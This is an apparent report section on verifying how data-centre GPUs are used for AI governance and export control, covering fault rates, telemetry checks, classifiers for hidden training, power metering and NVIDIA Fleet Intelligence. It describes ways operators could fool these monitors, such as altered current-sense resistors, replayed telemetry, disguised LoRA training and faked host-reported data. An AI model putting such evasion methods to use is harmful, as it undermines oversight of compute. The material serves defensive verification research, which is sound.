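Delta's servers were unavailable for an average of 0.88 hours after an A100 failure and 2.2 hours after an H100 failure. Individual cases varied widely. One H100 memory error led to a two-minute reboot, while another kept a server from accepting jobs for 19 hours.

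A GPU that is unavailable for nineteen hours, far longer than the eight-hour attack assumed earlier, may still be able to meet strict reporting deadlines. Delta's operators stop sending new jobs to the server, wait for its current jobs to finish, and then reboot it. During the wait, the GPU could answer attestation requests if the server can still reach it. So if an operator blamed a memory error for ten hours without reports, the verifier could accept that the error was real and still ask why the GPU had been unreachable for so long.

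Gaps in telemetry are much more common. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, found that optional counters could disappear for days. A missing telemetry reading, such as temperature, is therefore weaker evidence of tampering than a missing signed report.

### A few machines cause much of the trouble

Faults don't spread evenly across a cluster. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from calculation errors to just seven servers. If the faults had occurred at random among roughly 4,000 servers, they would probably have affected 37 different ones. Only four of 848 Delta GPUs of the A100's generation had memory errors that the GPU failed to contain, and one of the four produced 99% of these errors. In one case the error continued for 17 days and added more than a million duplicate entries to the logs.

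Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs. Operators excluded servers as a precaution or for being slow, as well as for confirmed defects, so this doesn't prove that the three had the worst hardware.

Meta's engineers use the term "lemon node" for a server that passes its health checks but repeatedly makes jobs fail. According to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), the cause can be a wrong setting, ageing or a hardware defect. Finding these servers reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

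A GPU that fails repeatedly is therefore more likely to be defective than attacked. But an attacker could choose a GPU known to be defective and disguise tampering as more of its usual faults. A verifier could respond by requiring operators to withdraw any GPU that fails repeatedly until someone has repaired or inspected it. This would be a small burden on an honest operator, since a defective GPU slows everyone's work and keeping one in service for months would be against the operator's own interest.

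Many faults also give some warning. At ByteDance, overheating faults followed sustained high temperatures, and failures to replace bad memory could follow a rise in memory errors. Falcon, a system Sun and colleagues trained to recognize such signs, caught 80% of overheating faults but only 42% of the memory-replacement failures. Its first warnings typically came 22 or 23 hours before the failure. Failures without a recognized warning are therefore normal, at least for memory.

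### Faults that arrive together

When many GPUs disappear at once, the cause is usually something they share, such as a network switch. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.051% of Alibaba's rack switches fail each month, so a cluster with 1,000 of them would lose one about every two months. Power is another shared cause. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of its server failures to power faults, and most NVLink faults to the switches that connect the GPUs. At ByteDance, facility and environmental problems accounted for 13% of repair tickets.

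Software can have the same effect on machines far apart. Salpekar and colleagues found that a firmware bug had stopped many solid-state drives from saving data, which interrupted training. A burst of failures is also likely after a bad update, such as the NVIDIA board firmware that can make GPUs drop off the bus during start-up. An innocent burst should follow the update's schedule and mostly affect machines with the new version. If the signed reports include firmware versions, the verifier can use them to check this.

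### Patterns that ordinary faults don't explain

These studies describe ordinary faults, not attacks. The claims below are inferences from how those faults work, and nobody has tested them on GPUs that have been tampered with.

Hundreds of failed boots on one chip, followed by perfectly normal operation, would be very odd. A chip that fails to boot is usually replaced, as Delta's operators did with four A100s. Meta generally fixed temporary hangs with a reboot, so such hangs don't explain hundreds of failures in a row. A loose connection might, because a technician can fix it by reseating the card, but then there should be a record of the visit between the last failed boot and the first successful one. Without any repair, the pattern looks much more like fault injection.

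A GPU that falls off the bus goes silent while the rest of its server keeps running, so this pattern can have an innocent cause. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) lists 69 GPU incidents at GWDG, a German computing centre, and 24 of them were of this kind. The GPU's return is more informative. The fix on Lablup's list is a server reboot, which should raise the TPM's reset count and restart the neighbouring GPUs too. If the GPU came back and nothing else had restarted, the operator would need to explain how. The explanation may be a GPU reset, which Delta's list also allows.

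When an A100 or H100 has an uncorrectable memory error, it marks the faulty row and substitutes a spare one at the next reset. If a GPU reports many such errors, resets, and then runs perfectly with no substituted rows, either the errors weren't ordinary memory faults or somebody restored an old copy of the GPU's records.

Absences that move through a cluster one GPU at a time would also be unusual. Suppose 50 GPUs each disappear once, on 50 different nights, for about five hours. No single GPU has a bad record, but the pattern doesn't look like a defect, which would tend to recur on the same machine, or a failed switch, which would remove many GPUs at once. Planned maintenance can look like this because operators often update a cluster in stages. In that case, the verifier should see new firmware on each GPU when it returns, and the operator should have announced the schedule before the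 first night.

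## Power, heat and utilization checked against the declared workload

A GPU can answer every attestation request on time, match every reference value and still do work that its operator hasn't declared. Its firmware measurements don't identify the program it runs, so a verifier has to infer the program from side effects. Computing takes time, uses electricity and produces heat, and the readings of all three have to be consistent with each other and with the declared workload.

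### How the readings limit one another

Most of a busy chip's power goes into switching its circuits. As an approximation,

$$P \approx P_0 + a\,C\,V^2 f$$

where $P_0$ is the power that the chip uses even when nothing switches, $a$ is the share of circuits that switch in each clock cycle, $C$ is their electrical capacitance, $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock frequency. A chip usually needs a higher voltage to run faster, so power rises more steeply than speed. Lowering the frequency by 20% and the voltage by 10% would cut the switching power by about 35%.

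Utilization is a poor measure of $a$. On NVIDIA GPUs, it is the share of time during which at least one program was running, so a program that uses only a small part of the chip can still give a reading of 100%. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, varied the power of an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, by running the same calculation on 1% to 100% of its processing units. High utilization with low power is therefore possible. Low utilization with high power is much harder to explain, because a GPU with nothing to run shouldn't draw several hundred watts for hours.

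Temperature follows power with a delay. If a chip starts at the temperature of its coolant, $T_c$, and then draws constant power, its temperature after time $t$ is roughly

$$T(t) = T_c + R\,P\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

where $R$ measures how poorly the cooling removes heat and $\tau$ measures how slowly the chip warms up. Suppose $R$ is 0.05 °C per watt and $\tau$ is 20 seconds, both invented. A chip drawing 600 W would settle 30 °C above its coolant and get 95% of the way there in a minute. If its power record then dropped to 100 W and its temperature stayed the same for the next ten minutes, either the cooling had changed or one of the readings was false. A chip's temperature can also change its clock skew, which gives a forger another record to keep consistent.

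The amount of arithmetic a chip can do is also limited to its peak rate multiplied by the time it ran. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as about 989 trillion operations a second for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, or $8.5 \times 10^{19}$ a day. If a developer claimed to have trained a model with $10^{25}$ operations on 1,000 H100s in 60 days, the claim would be impossible, because those GPUs could have done at most $5.1 \times 10^{24}$ and other chips must have done about half the work. Real training runs stay well below the peak, so a verifier could reasonably be suspicious of claims far below this limit.

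### Two declared hours of inference

The energy check works in the other direction, by finding work that the operator left out. Suppose an operator declares that an H100 spent a total of two hours yesterday on inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) and was idle for the other 22. The H100's power limit is 700 W. If it draws 100 W when idle, an invented figure, the declared day could have used at most

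$$2 \times 0.7 + 22 \times 0.1 = 3.6 \text{ kWh}.$$

A meter records 14.4 kWh over 24 hours, an average of 600 W. An hour at the power limit uses 0.6 kWh more than an idle hour, so the 10.8 kWh that the declared workload doesn't explain represents at least 18 hours of undeclared work. A 5% error in the meter would change this estimate by only about an hour.

The energy isn't enough to determine how much arithmetic the GPU did in the 22 hours that the operator declared as idle. At its peak rate, the GPU could have done up to $7.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations in that time, 11 times as many as in the two declared hours.

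Even if the GPU drew 250 W while waiting for requests, the day's total would be at most 6.9 kWh, less than half of what the meter recorded. The operator therefore could not explain the reading by saying that requests arrived in small numbers all day and kept the GPU from returning to its idle state. The verifier can measure the waiting power on a similar server instead of accepting the operator's figure.

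This check works because the operator declared so little work. If the operator had declared 22 hours of heavy inference, the energy used would have matched the declaration even if the GPU had been training a new model. To tell training from inference, the verifier needs to know what training looks like in the readings.

### Recognizing a workload from telemetry

Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, published monitoring logs from an MIT computing cluster, which recorded processor, memory and file use alongside physical readings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used 3,430 labelled jobs from the dataset to test whether software could recognize what a GPU was running. They hoped to help data centres use their machines more efficiently, and neither of these early studies was about detecting cheating.

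Each job trained one of 26 types of neural network on NVIDIA's V100 GPUs. The researchers used one-minute samples of seven readings, which covered utilization, memory, temperature and power and were recorded about nine times a second. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It identified the type of network correctly 93.0% of the time from the middle minute of a job but only 81.8% from the first, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in similar ways.

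This classifier used only 28 numbers for each sample, which described how much each reading varied and how the readings varied together. Someone who forges each reading separately could therefore be caught, because individually plausible readings can still have implausible relationships. However, every job in the test was a training job and nobody tried to disguise one, so the 93% result is weak evidence that a verifier could find hidden training.

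*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a 2025 project by Chen, Chien and colleagues that looked for anomalies in more than 30 AI models without labelled examples. The paper also cites WAVE, a 2026 system that distinguished families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. WAVE relies on detailed performance counters, and collecting them makes a program take at least 13 times as long, which is too slow for continuous monitoring in a data centre.

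Rahman and Tajdari tried to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that NVIDIA's software can collect once a second without slowing the GPU. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of the jobs, 867 were training, including 421 that they had disguised as something else. A random forest that examined 30 seconds of readings at a time was 98.2% accurate.

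They then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A real operator could invent a new one, so the researchers also tested each disguise on a classifier that had trained only on the others:

| Type of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on undisguised work | Detected after training on other disguises |
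|---|---|---|
| Changing the pattern of utilization | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with access to the previous classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average in the last column was 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier and 92.2% for all disguises. The lowest result, 42.6%, was for a disguise that hid small training updates among a lot of inference. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added parameters. This result matters more for rules about modifying existing models, where LoRA may be all an operator needs, than for rules about training large new ones.

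The headline accuracy understates the problem of false alarms. The classifier misclassified other work as training in 3.1% of cases. At that rate, it would flag about 300 of 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted inference in any half-minute. A verifier could require many flags over several hours before acting, but this helps less if the same unusual service triggers a false alarm every time it runs.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy gives the verifier a lasting advantage, because an operator can spread out the energy that training uses but can't avoid using it. Training runs text forward through the model, as inference does, and then backward to work out how to change the model. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

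A GPU's energy use is weak evidence of whether it ran training or inference, because the verifier doesn't know how much text the GPU processed. An operator who trained on a billion words could declare inference on three billion and account for all the energy. The verifier would need independent evidence that those three billion words were processed, perhaps from customers' records or from a device that measures the traffic leaving the building.

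All these results also depend on true readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't disable, forge or replay the telemetry, which they say would require hardware protections.

### How accurate the sensors are

A modern GPU measures its own power by passing the supply current through a small resistor and measuring the voltage across it. Yang and colleagues studied these readings on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked them against an external meter on the GPUs they could physically access. NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of 5 W, but the error was usually proportional to the power, at up to about 5%. At the H100's 700 W power limit, a 5% error would be 35 W.

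The size of the error varied from card to card but was very steady for any one card. On an RTX 3090, the relationship between reported and actual power was almost perfectly linear. A verifier could therefore compare a card's readings with an external meter's once and use the result to correct later readings. If a card that had read 3% low for a year suddenly read 20% low, the verifier should suspect a faulty or altered sensor.

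Across a large cluster, errors that differ randomly from card to card would mostly cancel out. Yang and colleagues warn that the errors may not cancel, because a batch of slightly inaccurate resistors could bias thousands of cards in the same direction.

The timing of the measurements causes larger errors. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds but bases it on only 25 of them. The H100's "instant" reading works the same way, while its default reading is an average over a full second. For one short program on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 W depending on which moments the sensor sampled. For a load that rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the error in the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays to the load reduced this to below 5%.

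These errors should matter little for a daily total, unless the workload stays synchronized with the sensor. Training repeats the same few operations for weeks, so a verifier shouldn't rule this out. The one-second average is safer for energy checks, and the faster reading is better for seeing the pattern of the work.

Evidence for newer GPUs is thinner. Rahman and Tajdari used a consumer smart plug to measure the power drawn by a desktop computer with an RTX 5080, a gaming GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A line fitted to the readings from 13 ordinary workloads showed wall power rising by 0.97 W for every extra watt the GPU reported. The figure should be slightly above 1, because a computer's power supply wastes some electricity as heat. Individual readings typically differed from the line by 38 W. The test rules out gross errors in that card's reported power, but it can't replace a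 precise measurement of a data-centre GPU.

### Altered sensors and replayed readings

Hobbyists already make graphics cards under-report their power. Many cards slow down when they reach a power limit, and some enthusiasts get around it by altering the resistor that the card uses to measure current. The firmware assumes that the resistor still has its original value, so it calculates

$$P_{\text{reported}} = P_{\text{actual}} \times \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{expected}}}.$$

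If the resistance of a GPU's current-sense resistor were a third lower than the firmware expects, a GPU drawing 600 W would report 400 W, and its attestation would still pass.

Altering the resistor would not reduce the chip's heat. With the cooling in the earlier example, a chip drawing 400 W should be 20 °C warmer than its coolant, but this one would be 30 °C warmer. Dust or a failing pump could cause the same difference, but both would normally develop gradually or affect neighbouring GPUs as well. An inspector could also find the altered resistor by looking at the board. To hide a whole cluster's energy use, an operator would have to alter thousands of boards and keep inspectors away from all of them.

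Replaying old readings is easier because it needs only software. An operator could record a GPU's telemetry during a week of real inference and send it again while the GPU trains a model. The readings would be consistent with each other because they all came from a real workload. A fresh nonce and a signature on each batch of readings would prevent this. Without them, the verifier has to compare the readings with something outside the operator's recording, such as the current coolant temperature or electricity use.

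### Puzzles for a GPU that nobody trusts

If a verifier can't trust anything the GPU reports about itself, it can give the GPU a task and time the answer. A busy GPU should take longer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested four tasks of this kind. They consider four sets of assumptions about trust:

- the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU
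- the verifier trusts a protected program on the server but not the GPU
- the server and GPU both use confidential computing, which doesn't fully account for how the GPU is used
- the verifier trusts the server but not the GPU

They concentrate on the first case, which is the hardest. Each puzzle includes a nonce, and the verifier checks both the answer and the time it took.

| Puzzle | Task | Main result |
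|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try random inputs until one has a hash below a set value | On a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU, a large language model delayed the answers more than a small one |
| Verifiable delay function | Do a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before | Much steadier times than proof of work, with delays when a model used the same general-purpose processors |
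| Matrix multiplication | Multiply very large matrices on the tensor cores, the circuits that do most AI arithmetic | On an H100, larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Calculate a hash from random data that the verifier stored in the GPU's memory | On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the server's memory instead |

Proof of work needs many repetitions because how long each puzzle takes depends heavily on luck. The times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. After 300 puzzles, the number used in the T4 comparison, the average is still uncertain by about 6%, so a hidden job that took up only a few percent of the GPU could easily go unnoticed. Matrix puzzles of the same type, by contrast, have the same difficulty. All three calculation puzzles use a lot of power and slow down legitimate work.

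The memory test is more practical in some ways. The researchers put 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory and queried it at unpredictable intervals of up to two minutes. When they also loaded a 72-billion-parameter model, there wasn't enough room for both, so part of the random data moved to the server's memory and the answers became noticeably slower. The test used almost no extra power, but it occupied most of the 80 GB on a standard H100. That might be acceptable for a GPU that is supposed to be idle, but an operator with a legitimate large model to run would have good reason to refuse the test.

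Monfared and colleagues call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage" and don't claim that the measurements prove anything or resist every attack. They haven't set thresholds for raising an alarm or calculated the tests' error rates. A slow answer shows only that something else was using the GPU, so it is most useful when the operator has declared the GPU idle.

In a cluster of identical GPUs, an operator could keep one H100 free to answer puzzles for a busy one. The proposed check uses small differences in rounding to identify the model of GPU that answered, so it couldn't distinguish two H100s, and it accepts answers from any GPU of the right model. Sending puzzles to every GPU at once would make this substitution much harder, since each free GPU could cover for only a few others before the answers became late.

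### A probe on the power cable

A regulator could avoid the GPU's sensors and measure the current in its power cable with a probe whose readings the operator's software can't alter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this on one H200. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that detects changes in current, around the cable and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

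Researchers recorded 17 language models during training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not trained on. Most of the useful information was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second. Accuracy was still about 95% when they reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 readings a second, so a regulator might be able to use a much cheaper instrument.

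The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the GPU updated the model's parameters. Power drops because this step moves a lot of data but does comparatively little arithmetic, and inference has no such step.

The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training, in which the GPU worked in smaller bursts, slowed down or did decoy inference between training steps. These reduced training speed by 28–69%. At a 69% reduction, an operator would need more than three times as many GPU-hours to train the same model. The decoy work would also still appear on the electricity bill.

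When each disguise was left out of training in turn, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth, LoRA training mixed with decoy inference, was again the hardest to detect, at 48–88%. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp introduced the rule to catch this disguise, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the rule would work against a new one.

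The test conditions also favoured the classifier. Every training recording contained at least one complete update of the model, whereas a large training run might go longer than five seconds between updates. The inference recordings included only the stage in which a model reads a prompt, but real services also write answers word by word and handle many users at once. The researchers tested a single GPU, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work on other hardware.

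The probe doesn't respond to steady current, so it can't measure total energy. It could help identify the kind of work, but the regulator would need an ordinary electricity meter to find the undeclared 18 hours in the earlier example. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect the probes would need protection against tampering and probably continuous monitoring on site.

### What a rack meter adds

Electricity meters are much simpler to install than a high-speed probe on every GPU. A meter on the cable supplying a server rack measures the rack's total power, which has to equal the combined power of the GPUs, processors, fans and other parts. An operator who forges the GPU readings therefore has to forge the meter's reading too, or get the missing electricity from somewhere else.

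Total power draw can also reveal the extra computation used to disguise a workload. In Rahman and Tajdari's desktop tests, the computer normally drew 68–80 W more than the GPU reported. Four types of disguise kept the CPU so busy that the difference rose to 180–230 W. The smart plug recorded this extra power, but the GPU's telemetry did not show it.

A meter's accuracy limits what tampering it can detect. Suppose a rack with 32 H100s draws 40 kW and its meter is accurate to 1%, or 400 W. If one GPU had an altered resistor that made it under-report by 200 W, the discrepancy would fall within the meter's error. If all 32 under-reported by the same amount, the discrepancy would be 6.4 kW, far above the error. Metering each eight-GPU server separately, at about 10 kW per server, would reduce the error to 100 W and make one altered GPU detectable. Rack meters are therefore best at detecting large-scale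 tampering, which is also the main concern of most governance proposals.

A meter's total does not show which GPU used the electricity, or whether 16 of the 32 GPUs worked hard while the rest were idle or all 32 worked at a moderate rate. It also excludes any power that arrives by another route, such as a second cable or a battery charged elsewhere. An inspector would have to check the wiring, and the regulator would have to seal the meter.

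Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), propose combining several kinds of measurement. In their design, a small, externally auditable processor monitors each accelerator, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. They list five possible sources of data: the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. They value power because it is difficult to falsify without physical changes and can serve as a check on the other four. An existing prototype uses high-resolution power measurements.

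One argument for comparing several sources is that an attacker would have to falsify all of them to avoid detection. This holds only if the sources are independent. If power, temperature and utilization readings all pass through the same GPU firmware, an attacker who controls it can falsify all three together. A signed counter, a network tap and a sealed electricity meter would be a much better combination, because no single piece of software controls them all.

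Even true readings need to be compared with a declared workload. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on trusted chips to confirm that it is real, then check whether it accounts for the computing power that the sensors imply. They list as a difficult open problem predicting how efficiently a given workload should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw. Without a good prediction, an operator could claim that its software was inefficient. If a declared training job could run at 40% of the chips' peak rate and the operator claimed 30%, the job would need only three-quarters of the declared GPU time. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that would leave the equivalent of 2,500 GPUs for other work.

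## NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence and missed check-ins

NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service that collects power, temperature, utilization and error readings from data-centre GPUs. On newer models it also checks firmware measurements. NVIDIA designed it to help operators find failing or underused GPUs, but it is the closest thing now in use to continuous tamper monitoring. In late 2026 the company began presenting it as a way to catch smuggling.

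### From optional tool to export control

NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025 as opt-in software that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners.

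On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. A neocloud is a cloud company that specializes in renting out GPUs for AI. NVIDIA says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

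TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's announcement gave no timetable and didn't explain how the company would verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has disclosed no penalties for failing to comply. NVIDIA still has some leverage, because official partners get preferred access to its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, who said his company would certainly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs.

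### What the agent sends

The customer installs an agent program on each server. The agent reads data but can't change the GPU's settings, so it can't stop a GPU that looks suspicious. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. The table below shows the items most relevant to tampering. Its last column is an inference from how attacks work, because NVIDIA's stated reasons mostly concern maintenance.

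| Item | NVIDIA's reason for collecting it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the server's last boot | To calculate uptime and detect frequent reboots | Repeated restarts |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | To find known faults and missing updates | A return to older firmware |
| GPU serial number and unique identifier | To track warranties and inventory | A replaced GPU |
| Lifetime memory errors | To decide which GPUs to retire first | Restored or edited records |
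| Processor and memory clock speeds | To find GPUs that are running too slowly | Activity that doesn't fit the declared workload |
| Power, and energy used since the driver last loaded | To account for electricity | Undeclared work; a driver reload |
| Public IP address | To trace connections to the internet | A change of location |

The boot time is less useful than a count of restarts. The agent sends the boot time when it changes, so an ordinary reboot should produce a new value. But if a server fails to start 500 times and then succeeds, the agent runs only after the last attempt and reports a single new boot time. Fault injection would probably produce this pattern. Resetting only the GPU changes neither the boot time nor the TPM's counts.

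The energy total covers part of this gap because it restarts from zero when the driver reloads, and resetting a GPU usually means reloading the driver. If a GPU averages 600 W and its server last booted a week ago, the total should be about 100 kWh. A total of only 3 kWh would mean the driver reloaded about five hours ago. A driver update could explain the reload, but then the driver version should have changed too.

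The energy total should also agree with the power readings. If a GPU reported 100 W for eight hours, its total should rise by 0.8 kWh. A rise of 4.8 kWh would mean that the GPU had averaged 600 W and that somebody had edited the power readings but not the total. An altered current sensor would probably falsify both, so this test would miss it.

The clock readings can't be used to measure clock skew because they give the speed of the GPU's processors and memory in megahertz, not the time on a free-running counter. At 2,000 MHz, a change of one megahertz is 500 parts per million, about nine times the whole range of skews that Kohno and colleagues found among 69 PCs.

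### Error counts that should never fall

The agent reports memory errors over two periods, a recent one and the GPU's lifetime. For each period, it gives one count of single-bit errors, which the GPU can repair, and another of double-bit errors, which it can't. NVIDIA marks the lifetime counts as "monotonically increasing".

Suppose a GPU reports 1,840 lifetime single-bit errors on Monday and 1,790 on Tuesday. A lifetime count shouldn't fall, so the verifier should first check whether the serial number has changed. If it is the same GPU, the stored count may be corrupted, a technician may have cleared it, or somebody may have restored an older copy of the GPU's flash memory. NVIDIA should tell verifiers which of its maintenance tools, if any, can clear the count. Otherwise, an operator can always claim that a technician cleared it.

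The recent count provides a second check. Let $L$ be the lifetime count and $S$ the recent count of the same kind of error. If the GPU ran without a reset or driver reload between two readings, both counts should have risen by the same amount:

$$L_2 - L_1 = S_2 - S_1.$$

The GPU may save the lifetime count with a short delay, so a verifier should ignore small differences. A large difference would suggest that somebody edited one count without the other.

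These tests work only if errors happen often enough. At the rate seen on Delta's H100s, fewer than 1% of GPUs would have a new uncorrectable error in a month. An attacker who restored a month-old copy of a GPU's records would therefore leave the double-bit count correct more than 99% of the time. Single-bit errors should be more common, so their count should be a better test.

After a double-bit error, the GPU normally replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, which should leave another trace. The agent reports how many rows the GPU has replaced and whether a replacement is still pending, so an attacker who deletes the error from the records also has to hide the replacement.

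### Which data the GPU signs

NVIDIA offers monitoring and cryptographic attestation as parts of the same service, but its documentation describes a separate route for each. This suggests that the GPU does not sign everything the agent sends.

For the integrity check, the agent sends the GPU's signed firmware measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA says these checks run daily or on demand. Sample evidence in NVIDIA's documentation contains a nonce, the driver and VBIOS versions, a certificate and a block of encoded evidence, but has no fields for power, clocks or error counts.

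Telemetry comes from NVIDIA's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager, which runs on the server. The agent stores the readings in a database on the same server, and an exporter converts them to a standard format and sends them to the service. The package list that NVIDIA (2026) published with the agent's code shows the exporter and the attestation code separately, and the exporter's description doesn't mention a signature from the GPU.

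NVIDIA's documentation describes a device signature only for the measurements. NVIDIA doesn't state that the telemetry is unsigned, but it would probably have mentioned such a valuable feature if the GPU signed the telemetry too. A verifier should therefore treat the boot times, error counts, clocks and power readings as host-reported. The agent's reports and the signed check both include versions, so the verifier can compare them.

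The agent must identify itself to the service. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that it exchanges a key from the customer's account for an access token, which it stores on the server. The token shows which customer enrolled the server, but not that a GPU produced the readings. An operator with administrator rights could use it to send invented readings. Because the agent's code is public, customers can confirm what it collects, but a dishonest operator can also build an altered version.

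Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. An H100 or H200 can join the service, but the host reports all of its data. This matters for smuggling because the chips investigators have traced are older models. Tom's Hardware cites a study by the nonprofit C4ADS that followed $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and AD102-series GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence can't attest any of them. The limitation will matter less as operators replace older GPUs, but that will take years.

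### What a missed check-in means

A check-in is missed when the service doesn't receive telemetry or a signed result that it expects. An operator can cause this with ordinary administrator commands that stop the agent, cancel its enrolment or make it write to local files instead of the network. NVIDIA provides these commands for legitimate uses, such as retiring a server or collecting data at a site with no internet connection.

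The pattern of missing data says more than the gap itself:

| What is missing | Innocent causes | Possible tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from a whole site | A new firewall or proxy setting; a network failure; a fault at NVIDIA's end | The operator disconnected the site to hide a large change |
| Everything from one server | An expired token; a reboot; maintenance of the agent's database; retirement | Somebody opened or moved the server |
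| One GPU, while its neighbours continue | The GPU fell off the bus; a repair | Somebody removed the GPU |
| The signed check, while telemetry continues | Missing attestation software; a fault in the attestation service | The GPU can't produce a valid report, or isn't there, and the host is inventing its telemetry |
| Telemetry, while the signed check continues | The monitoring software crashed | The operator is hiding the workload |

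A missing signed check deserves the most attention when telemetry keeps arriving for days without it. If the GPU really is running at 600 W and the server can reach NVIDIA, there are few reasons the GPU couldn't sign a report. The operator could be asked to reinstall the attestation software, and if that doesn't work, an inspector should look at the GPU.

A single missed check means very little. The fault rates at Delta and in Lablup's cluster suggest that about 30 GPUs a day would need a reset in a fleet of 100,000. If each fault took a server with eight GPUs offline for 2.2 hours, the average after an H100 failure at Delta, the expected number of GPUs offline at the time of their daily check would be

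$$30 \times 8 \times \frac{2.2}{24} = 22.$$

Planned maintenance and network problems would cause more false alarms. The service could avoid most of them by trying again when the server came back. A GPU that still hadn't produced a signed report after several days would then be unusual enough to investigate.

Daily checks are too infrequent to catch the eight-hour attack assumed earlier. Telemetry arrives much more often, but the operator could fake readings while the GPU was away. Extra checks at random times would help if someone other than the operator could start them. NVIDIA says customers can view results in their own dashboards and download reports, but doesn't say whether an export-control officer can request a check. An auditor would do better to get the results directly from NVIDIA's service, since an operator could edit a downloaded report.

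The service is also weaker because NVIDIA has published no penalty for missed check-ins. An operator with a tampered GPU would do better to send nothing than to send a report that fails. The remedy could be fairly mild. For example, NVIDIA could allow three days for repairs and then send an inspector to the site. It already visits customers after delivery to check that the GPUs are still there. The inspector could compare the serial numbers on the boards with those in the service, and request a fresh signed report from each GPU while standing in front of it.

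### Locating a GPU by network delay

The agent collects two clues to a GPU's location that an operator can easily falsify. The public IP address shows where the server's traffic joins the internet, but the operator can route that traffic through another country. The "compute zone" is a label the operator chooses.

Network latency is harder to falsify. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's software also uses it to estimate where GPUs are. The agent's list of collected data doesn't include latency, though NVIDIA's servers could time the responses themselves. NVIDIA hasn't published how accurate the location estimates are.

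The best possible accuracy follows from the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a verifier receives an answer after $t$ milliseconds, and the GPU spent $p$ of them preparing it, then the distance to the GPU in kilometres is

$$d \leq 200 \times \frac{t-p}{2} = 100\,(t-p).$$

If an answer arrives after 5 milliseconds and took almost no time to prepare, the GPU is at most 500 kilometres away. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. The verifier should send many requests and use the quickest answer, since congestion can only delay an answer.

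An operator can add delay but can't remove it, so it can make a GPU appear farther away than it is, but not nearer. The verifier therefore needs a reference server close to the approved location. Suppose an operator claims that a GPU is in Kuala Lumpur when it is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A reference server in Kuala Lumpur would have to wait at least 25 milliseconds for an answer, so the operator couldn't meet a 5-millisecond limit. A reference server in San Francisco wouldn't expose the false claim, because Shenzhen is closer to San Francisco than Kuala Lumpur is, and the operator could wait an extra 25 milliseconds before answering.

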